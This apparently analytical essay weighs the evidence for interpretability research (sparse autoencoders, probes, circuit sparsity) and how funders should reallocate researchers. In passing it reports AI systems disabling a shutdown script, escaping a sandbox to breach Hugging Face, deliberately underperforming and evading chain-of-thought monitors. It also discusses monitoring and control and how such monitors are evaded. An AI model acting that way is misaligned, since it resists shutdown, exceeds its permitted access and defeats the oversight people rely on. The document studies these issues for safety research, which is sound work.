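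The team still recommended SAEs for exploration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. It also mentions one study in which SAEs detected personal information better than other methods, although other methods did better on English-only data.

### What 2026 added

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence against SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features to find. In the more realistic version of the experiment, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The best, TopK, recovered 43%.

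An SAE can score well while missing most features because common features account for most of the activity. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the rarest half of the features account for less than 1% of all activations, so an SAE could miss all of them with almost no effect on its score. If a model rarely represents deception, a feature for deception might be among these rare features.

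Another experiment, on real language models, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well an AI can explain the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
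| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Saliency maps did badly on a similar test. The result mainly discredits the measures, because a high score on them isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, since the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. In one of them, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction unrelated to it.

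*Position*, a 2026 defense of SAEs by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This claim fits most of the record, including Google DeepMind's experience. It fits the successful monitoring of Mythos Preview less well, because Anthropic started from a list of known concepts, and linear probes for those might have worked as well or better.

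The claim that SAEs are useful for discovery also needs a test against simple alternatives. A study could compare auditors who use SAEs with auditors who spend the same effort reading transcripts, and count the previously unknown problems each group finds that are later confirmed. Without such a test, supporters could defend any method that loses a measurable comparison by calling it "useful for discovery."

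### Repeated losses to simpler methods

A loss is most damaging when the method's supporters chose the task, expected to win, and gave the alternative no extra resources. The harmful-intent test nearly meets these conditions. But SAEs lost to a linear probe, which also uses the model's activations, so the result was a loss for SAEs rather than for interpretability.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team guessed from the model's written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. They saw no reason to try more complicated methods.

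Some people in the field object to judging interpretability by such comparisons. They say the work can be scored by what researchers learn about a model or by whether some practical measure improves. Interpretability requires extra work on a model's internals that competing methods avoid. If researchers have to beat those methods to continue, only work that improves the measure will survive, and nobody will ask whether it produced any understanding.

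The critics think tools like natural language autoencoders could end up failing both as explanations and as reliable monitors. The autoencoders can invent details, and researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description. The critics would rather researchers commit either to understanding models or to improving a measure.

This is a good objection to using comparisons to choose every research project. A funder who backed only the winners of such comparisons would have stopped many slow sciences at the beginning. But the objection doesn't protect the insurance defense, whose supporters promise a practical result. People who raise money to catch deceptive models can't reject a comparison with other ways of catching them.

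An SAE could also hardly have beaten the linear probe on the harmful-intent test, because the probe was nearly perfect. Losing to a simple method is stronger evidence against interpretability when simple methods do badly. The results on AuditBench's hardest models, where internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful, are therefore a worse sign than the SAE results. If this continued with better investigators and with models whose flaws nobody had planted, it would count against the whole program.

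### Explanation error that stops shrinking

If researchers are gradually reverse-engineering models, the part they can't explain should shrink. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign of this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team adds that larger SAEs capture concepts that were previously in the unexplained part. That part therefore contains real information as well as noise.

More data may not help much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one comparison on a small language model, ten times as much training data raised a measure of preserved performance from 0.972 to 0.977 and a score for how easy the features were to explain from 0.659 to 0.671. This evidence is limited because a small model may need less data than a frontier model.

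The best counterargument is that SAE error is the wrong thing to watch. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He thinks progress shows first in simpler and more faithful explanations of what the model does.

He gives the example of a 2022 study of how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers' circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the researchers didn't try to explain the model's other main components.

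Gao and his colleagues train new models to have far fewer internal connections, an approach called circuit sparsity. They can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

Gao's group also tests its circuits more strictly. To check whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average and see whether the model still does the task. Gao's group averages over all kinds of training text, whereas the 2022 researchers averaged over examples of the task, which can leave helpful information in place.

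This is progress on understanding, but part of it comes from building models that are easier to understand. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the approach to existing models. Until they do, the comparison with 2022 shows that simple circuits can exist, but not whether ordinary models contain any.

Gao also admits that every current technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest proposed tests of understanding. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and try to move gradually to stronger ones, which is reasonable for a young field. It would be a sign of failure if, after several years of work, scores on the strongest tests were still zero and circuits on intermediate tests had stopped getting simpler or more faithful. A plateau in SAE error alone would be much weaker evidence.

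One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require knowing all of the model's detail, to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. A looser standard might be achievable, but the commenter asks why anyone would call that ambitious. Like the argument from compression, this is a reason to expect the error to level off above zero.

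### A widening gap between the models explained and the models deployed

Gao hopes that better measures could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. If researchers achieved this in 2027, they would be nine years behind the frontier. To catch up, they would have to cover more than one year of model history per calendar year. If they covered three, they would catch up in another four and a half years.

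Gao answers that researchers can learn from small models. They might find patterns that recur in larger ones, and they would learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that circuit sparsity itself can't scale to frontier models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, however, reports no signs that techniques for building understandable models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier.

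How far interpretability lags behind new models depends on how much understanding one wants. Anthropic applied SAEs, steering and activation verbalizers to Mythos Preview before releasing it, so tools that give a partial picture have almost no lag. The lag is longest for rigorous explanations, which the strongest safety claims would require. A growing lag therefore counts against the hope of certifying models as safe long before it counts against monitoring them.

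Changes in architecture could widen the gap suddenly. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Researchers might have to refit or rethink tools designed for a single pass. If every new architecture made them start over, their knowledge would never accumulate. But if they could adapt their tools within weeks, as they usually can when retraining a linear probe, the change would matter much less.

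Gao argues that a safety method is more likely to survive such changes, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works. Researchers could test this after the next change in architecture by comparing how many circuit-based findings still hold with how many results from probes and prompting do.

### Findings that arrive after release

Even a correct explanation can't affect a release that has already happened. Researchers in the Chinchilla study took months to explain part of one task. If such an analysis took nine months and a new model came out every three months, three newer models would be out by the time the analysis was finished.

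A late finding can still be useful if it applies to the next model. Anthropic developed its steering test for evaluation awareness on Sonnet 4.5 and reused it on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The delay is serious only if researchers have to start again with each model. A developer could measure this by recording how long each internal analysis took, when the release decision was due, and how much of the work carried over to the next model.

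Probes avoid the delay because they can run while a model is working. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), activation probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use and can alert human responders, as Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

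OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to help, but OpenAI knew about the attack when it improved the system. The replay also doesn't show how much the probes contributed, since the system's other layers might have caught the agents on their own.

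Late results currently count only against slow reverse engineering. They would count against the wider interpretability program if probes and other quick tools kept missing problems that researchers could explain only months later.

### When the rival methods get worse

All four signs depend partly on how well other methods work. Researchers can often read a reasoning model's intentions in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) offered further reassurance, because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily hide anything in it.

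By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write incriminating things there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also get past the company's internal monitors during some sabotage tasks.

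These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that the model hides its intentions in ordinary use. The company found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also judged Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

But models may continue to become harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing down the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning says. Better base models and some architecture changes improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. The researchers call these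 imperfect measures but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

This supports the insurance defense's claim about behavioral methods, but not its claim that internal methods will succeed where they fail. Let $b$ be the share of deceptive models that behavioral methods catch, and let $w$ be the share of the remaining models that internal methods catch. Interpretability then catches an additional share of

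$$(1-b)\,w.$$

If $b$ fell from 80% to 60%, the most that interpretability could add would double, from 20% to 40% of deceptive models. Its actual contribution would rise from 2% to 4% if $w$ were 10%, but would stay at zero if $w$ were zero. The findings about Astra are evidence that $b$ is falling, but they provide almost no evidence about $w$.

Less readable reasoning could raise or lower $w$. If models write down less of their thinking, the unwritten part still takes place in their activations, where internal tools might detect it. But researchers often check internal readings against what a model writes, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's cover-ups, and this check gets weaker as the text becomes less informative. Google DeepMind's team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but hard to study the problem productively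 before anyone knows what such models will look like.

OpenAI says Astra's results underscore the need for auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra's evasion tests would be a good place to measure $w$. OpenAI could mix the runs in which the model evaded chain-of-thought monitors with harmless runs, then report how many of the evasive runs an activation probe flags at a fixed false-alarm rate.

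## When should effort move elsewhere, and how much?

Disappointing results can justify assigning the next researcher to other work without justifying closing the program. The next person's contribution depends on how many people already work on the problem, and it may be small even if the first fifty were well worth hiring.

Suppose each doubling of a field adds the same value, so that $n$ interpretability researchers are worth $a\ln n$ and $m$ other safety researchers are worth $b\ln m$. The best split then has $n/m=a/b$. If the best split of 600 researchers puts 150 in interpretability, $a$ is a third of $b$. If bad results then halve $a$, the next interpretability researcher is worth half as much as the next one elsewhere. But the best number in interpretability falls only to 86, so an organizer should move 64 of the 150 researchers elsewhere.

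The logarithm makes the first few researchers so valuable that closing a field can never be the best option in this calculation. But a team of two or three might achieve nothing, so a funder may have to choose between a team big enough to function and no team.

### People and money

Nobody has a reliable count of interpretability researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The organizations it labels as interpretability employ 122 people, about a fifth of the technical total. But it gives each organization only one label, so it counts all 40 people listed at Anthropic as interpretability and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind or 15 at OpenAI, although both of those companies have interpretability teams.

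The estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a final guess. One commenter noticed that the author's revisions to earlier years' estimates had all been upward, and suggested that the 2025 figure was also too low, by 50–100%. The technical field had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, 600 people in 2025 would become roughly 730 in 2026.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by topic instead. It estimates that 100–200 people work on reverse engineering, 50–100 on SAEs and related methods, 10–100 on chain-of-thought monitoring, and 5–50 on AI control, which is research on using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Its compilers are not specialists in most of these topics and spent about two hours on each. Its 14 categories of work on model internals add up to 380–930 people, but that total is high partly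 because some researchers are counted in several categories.

In his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda estimated that "a couple of hundred people" were working on interpretability. If that is right, between a fifth and a third of technical safety researchers worked on it in 2025.

Funding figures are less useful, because funders rarely report how much goes to each research area. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals include some double counting. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. However, the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and Manifund doesn't say what share of any funder's money supports interpretability.

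*A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million in recorded grants for interpretability, and scientific attention about 37 times greater than that sum would predict. The grant figure must miss nearly all the spending, since Anthropic's 40 interpretability staff alone would cost $12 million a year if each cost $300,000. Grant records also leave out venture capital, including about $268 million invested in safety startups.

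Some philanthropic money is already going to alternatives. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control and had about ten staff in the 2025 count. *Funding* (2026) lists a Schmidt Sciences pilot program that offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect or reduce deceptive behavior. One grant and one pilot are too little to establish the overall split, but they are a reason not to assume that interpretability still dominates new funding as it dominated student projects in 2023.

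### Laboratories, funders and individuals

A company can redirect an interpretability team without dismissing anyone. Google DeepMind's team did this in 2025, when it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and began choosing practical safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons: progress on the ambitious goal had disappointed the team, and newer models had started to show behavior worth investigating, such as reward hacking and awareness of being tested. The team also lowered the priority of SAEs because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

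The researchers could change direction easily because they kept their colleagues, their access to models, and most of their skills. They could still manipulate activations, investigate one strange behavior in depth, and test competing explanations of it. They advise other interpretability researchers to look for safety problems where the same skills are useful.

The team believes the new approach has already proved more promising, but nobody ran the old approach alongside it. Some of the improvement may have come from having more interesting models to study, which could have helped the old approach too.

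A laboratory can also justify moving people to other work earlier than a funder can, because it knows which findings influenced a decision and which tools had failures that nobody published. But it needs some people who can examine a model's internals before a release, even if their research has stalled.

Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, so it can't count on other funders to rescue a program it cuts. Its withdrawal could end much of the interpretability work by people independent of the companies whose models need checking. The field itself would continue, since companies employ many of the researchers.

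An individual has to choose one job rather than a portfolio. Someone new to safety research has no interpretability expertise to lose, so the field's popularity should matter more to that person than to a veteran. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though the summary also gives reasons why the field still needs people. Nanda used to see it as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and now sees it as a "high chance of medium big deal". His newer view is a good reason to join a useful team, but a weaker reason to join a crowded field in the hope of a breakthrough.

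### What the recommendations disagree about

| Who | What they would reduce | What they would keep | What the advice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Resources for reverse engineering | Some exploration, and methods that study patterns across many neurons | Large models have no explanation short enough for people to use |
| Google DeepMind's team | Projects with no practical test | Reverse engineering as "one bet among several" | Regular feedback makes research progress faster |
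| Gao | Nothing specific | The pursuit of full understanding, alongside other approaches | Understanding will carry over to very different future models |
| A researcher on AI control | The emphasis on interpretability | Methods that help persuade others or make a known deceptive model safer to use | Developers will need to do both |

None of them gives a headcount or a budget. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott say they would plan as if mechanistic interpretability will fail. They want the attention it gets to depend on its track record rather than on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Google DeepMind's team takes a different position that could lead to the same budget. It says that ambitious work should continue, but that the next researcher will probably do more good on a practical problem.

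The same is true of the dispute over *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter thought Gao's goal of full understanding was unattainable, but liked most of the research, wanted it in the overall portfolio, and suspected the two of them might not disagree much about what to do.

Experiments could settle some of the remaining disagreements. Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger instead of printing messages from a program and guessing what went wrong. Another commenter on his post adds that a developer who trains or selects models using an internal signal favors models that evade it. Full understanding might let the developer fix the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. Researchers could test whether it is harder to evade by training some copies of a model against a simple probe and others against a circuit-based detector, then comparing how long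 each detector keeps working.

Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone is also a factual question. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that people will take strong action only if the evidence includes behavior that many of them can understand, so a suspicious probe reading wouldn't be enough. But internal tools could still be useful by leading auditors to behavior they would otherwise have struggled to find, even if executives ignored the readings. An experiment could test the prediction by giving decision-makers the same case with different kinds of evidence and recording which kind makes them delay a release.

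Timelines explain another part of the disagreement. Google DeepMind's team has a ten-year horizon and favors work that produces results sooner. The commenter who worried about hiding doubted that he disagreed much with skeptics about how promising the current projects are. He called a project promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone with a three-year deadline could accept every fact he cited and still fund something else.

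A short deadline can also be a reason to put more effort into interpretability. Amodei hopes the field will succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power", so he wants more people working on it. This makes sense only if more people would speed up the work enough to meet the deadline.

The researcher on AI control raised different goals in a comment on Nanda's post. A developer may want to convince others that a model is deceptive, or to keep using the model safely after discovering the deception. He thought it wasn't obvious that interpretability would help much with either. Better detection rates wouldn't address his concern, which is about what happens after detection. One reply was that an internal monitor could be useful in deployment if, for example, it detected a model reasoning about bioengineering while writing a cake recipe. That would at least give the developer a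 reason to block the response.

### Keeping a core

The more deeply a funder cuts, the longer it will take to rebuild if it later changes its mind. Wiblin reports that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that means from five to 200, the field doubled about once a year. At that pace, a field cut to five people would take about five years to return to 200, while a field cut to 50 would take about two.

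A second expansion could be faster, because the papers and software would still exist and some former researchers might return. But headcount doesn't measure skill, and newcomers need time to learn which results to distrust. People who train probes and steer models would preserve some of the expertise even if nobody worked on reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's experience suggests skills transfer from reverse engineering to practical work, but nobody has shown that they transfer equally well in the other direction.

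Potts is also cautious because he has watched research topics move from the edge of AI to its center. Generating text was once a niche task, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He worries about the damage he could do by steering people away from a topic that later becomes important. Keeping a small core of researchers limits that damage and takes few resources, but it doesn't require keeping the field at its present size.

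Another common argument for keeping a core is that automated researchers may make the work much faster. Google DeepMind's team already counts investigations that AI agents can carry out among the field's successes. Anthropic's auditing agents sometimes found a planted objective, but people had designed the tools and set the problem. These results show that agents can do part of an audit, but they are weak evidence that agents could invent a better way to look inside a model.

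The same prospect can be an argument for cutting now. If a company could run 1,000 automated researchers in 2029, each as productive as one person, they would do a year's work for 200 people in about ten weeks. Work done by 200 people throughout 2027 and 2028 would then have saved the company only about five months. The automated researchers might also choose better methods, which would make much of what people had learned about SAEs or circuits irrelevant. Some researchers who want to prepare for automated research would still use it to supervise and control AI systems before using it for interpretability.

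The calculation leaves out computing power, which 1,000 researchers would have to share. It also assumes that people can trust the results. If the automated researchers are the models that people want to check, someone has to test any new detection tool without relying on the models' own claims about it. This is a reason to keep people who can test methods, rather than a large group to invent them.

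### A worked review rule

A lab or funder could decide in advance how evidence will change its spending. For example, an organization might support 20 people who build internal tools for audits, such as probes and steering methods, and 10 who work on reverse engineering. It could schedule a review for January 31, 2028, using two tests.

The auditing test is the one proposed earlier to judge the insurance defense fairly, with the same 20-point margin over behavioral methods and the same limit on false alarms.

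The explanation test applies to reverse engineering. Researchers explain how an ordinary model produces some behavior, and a predictor uses the explanation to forecast what the model will do when the prompt changes. To pass, the forecasts must be at least five percentage points more accurate than those of a predictor that sees only transcripts. The interpretability tools Karvonen and colleagues tried gave no improvement on a similar task, so passing would be progress.

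How much effort the organization moves should depend on how much the result ought to change its mind. Suppose it thinks the audit tools have a 30% chance of being good enough. If it considers the contest 50% likely to be representative and uses the win rates from the earlier auditing example, a pass raises the 30% estimate to 44% and a failure lowers it to 19%. When a program is a small part of the whole safety field, the logarithmic rule changes its number of researchers roughly in proportion to its expected value. The audit team should therefore grow by about half after a pass or shrink by about 40% after a failure.

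The organization gives reverse engineering a 15% chance of working. It thinks a workable approach would pass the explanation test half the time, and an unworkable one 10% of the time. A pass raises the chance to 47%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. A failure again justifies cutting the team by about 40%. A pass would justify tripling the team, but the organization only doubles it in the first year, which is about as fast as the field has grown.

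| Auditing test | Explanation test | People on audit tools | People on reverse engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Pass | Fail | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Fail | Pass | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Fail | Fail | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If both tests fail, 12 people move to the behavioral methods that did best in the contest. The other 18 stay, because one contest with planted flaws isn't strong enough evidence to close everything. If both tests fail again, about 11 people would remain, only four of them on reverse engineering. After that, the organization should move those four into another team, because a smaller group could do little by itself.

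The organization also needs to consider whether anyone would use the tools. If the auditing test succeeds but no developer has stated in writing what reading of a model's internals would delay a release, the ten new people on audit tools should work on adoption. They could measure false alarms on real models and use internal readings to find behavior that would convince an executive.

The rule doesn't determine how large the program should be at the start. Hendrycks might begin with three people and Amodei with 100, but they could still agree on which results should make the number rise or fall, and by roughly what proportion.

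### How people could game the rule

Supporters could run several contests and publish only the best result. If internal tools had no advantage and each contest had a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten contests would produce at least one pass 40% of the time. The organization should therefore register a single contest in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

A team could also win mainly by prompting and then credit a probe that contributed nothing. To check this, the organizers could repeat a sample of successful audits without the internal tool. Separate budgets prevent a related problem, in which a success with probes is used to justify more funding for circuits. Labels matter when they determine who gets funded, even if they may not matter when researchers choose projects.

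Skeptics could cheat too, by choosing flaws that are obvious from transcripts or by giving the internal tools to auditors who don't know how to use them. Supporters and skeptics should each be able to veto the other side's auditors, and someone outside both groups should plant the flaws.

Supporters would benefit from delaying the contest if a missing result left the budget unchanged, and skeptics would benefit from blocking it if a missing result counted as a failure. The organization can avoid most of these incentives by paying for the contest when it adopts the rule, and by treating a missing result as a failure only if the program's own staff caused the delay.

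It should also forbid changing the rule once anyone has seen results. Anthropic may have had good reasons for retiring its interpretability goal after the target date, but by then outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse.

The rule could distort research even if nobody cheats. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises this worry about making researchers compete with behavioral methods. In 2027, people whose jobs depend on a 2028 review will start choosing problems that resemble the tests. The organizers can make this less rewarding by announcing the kind of test early but choosing the models and behaviors only after researchers have submitted their methods.
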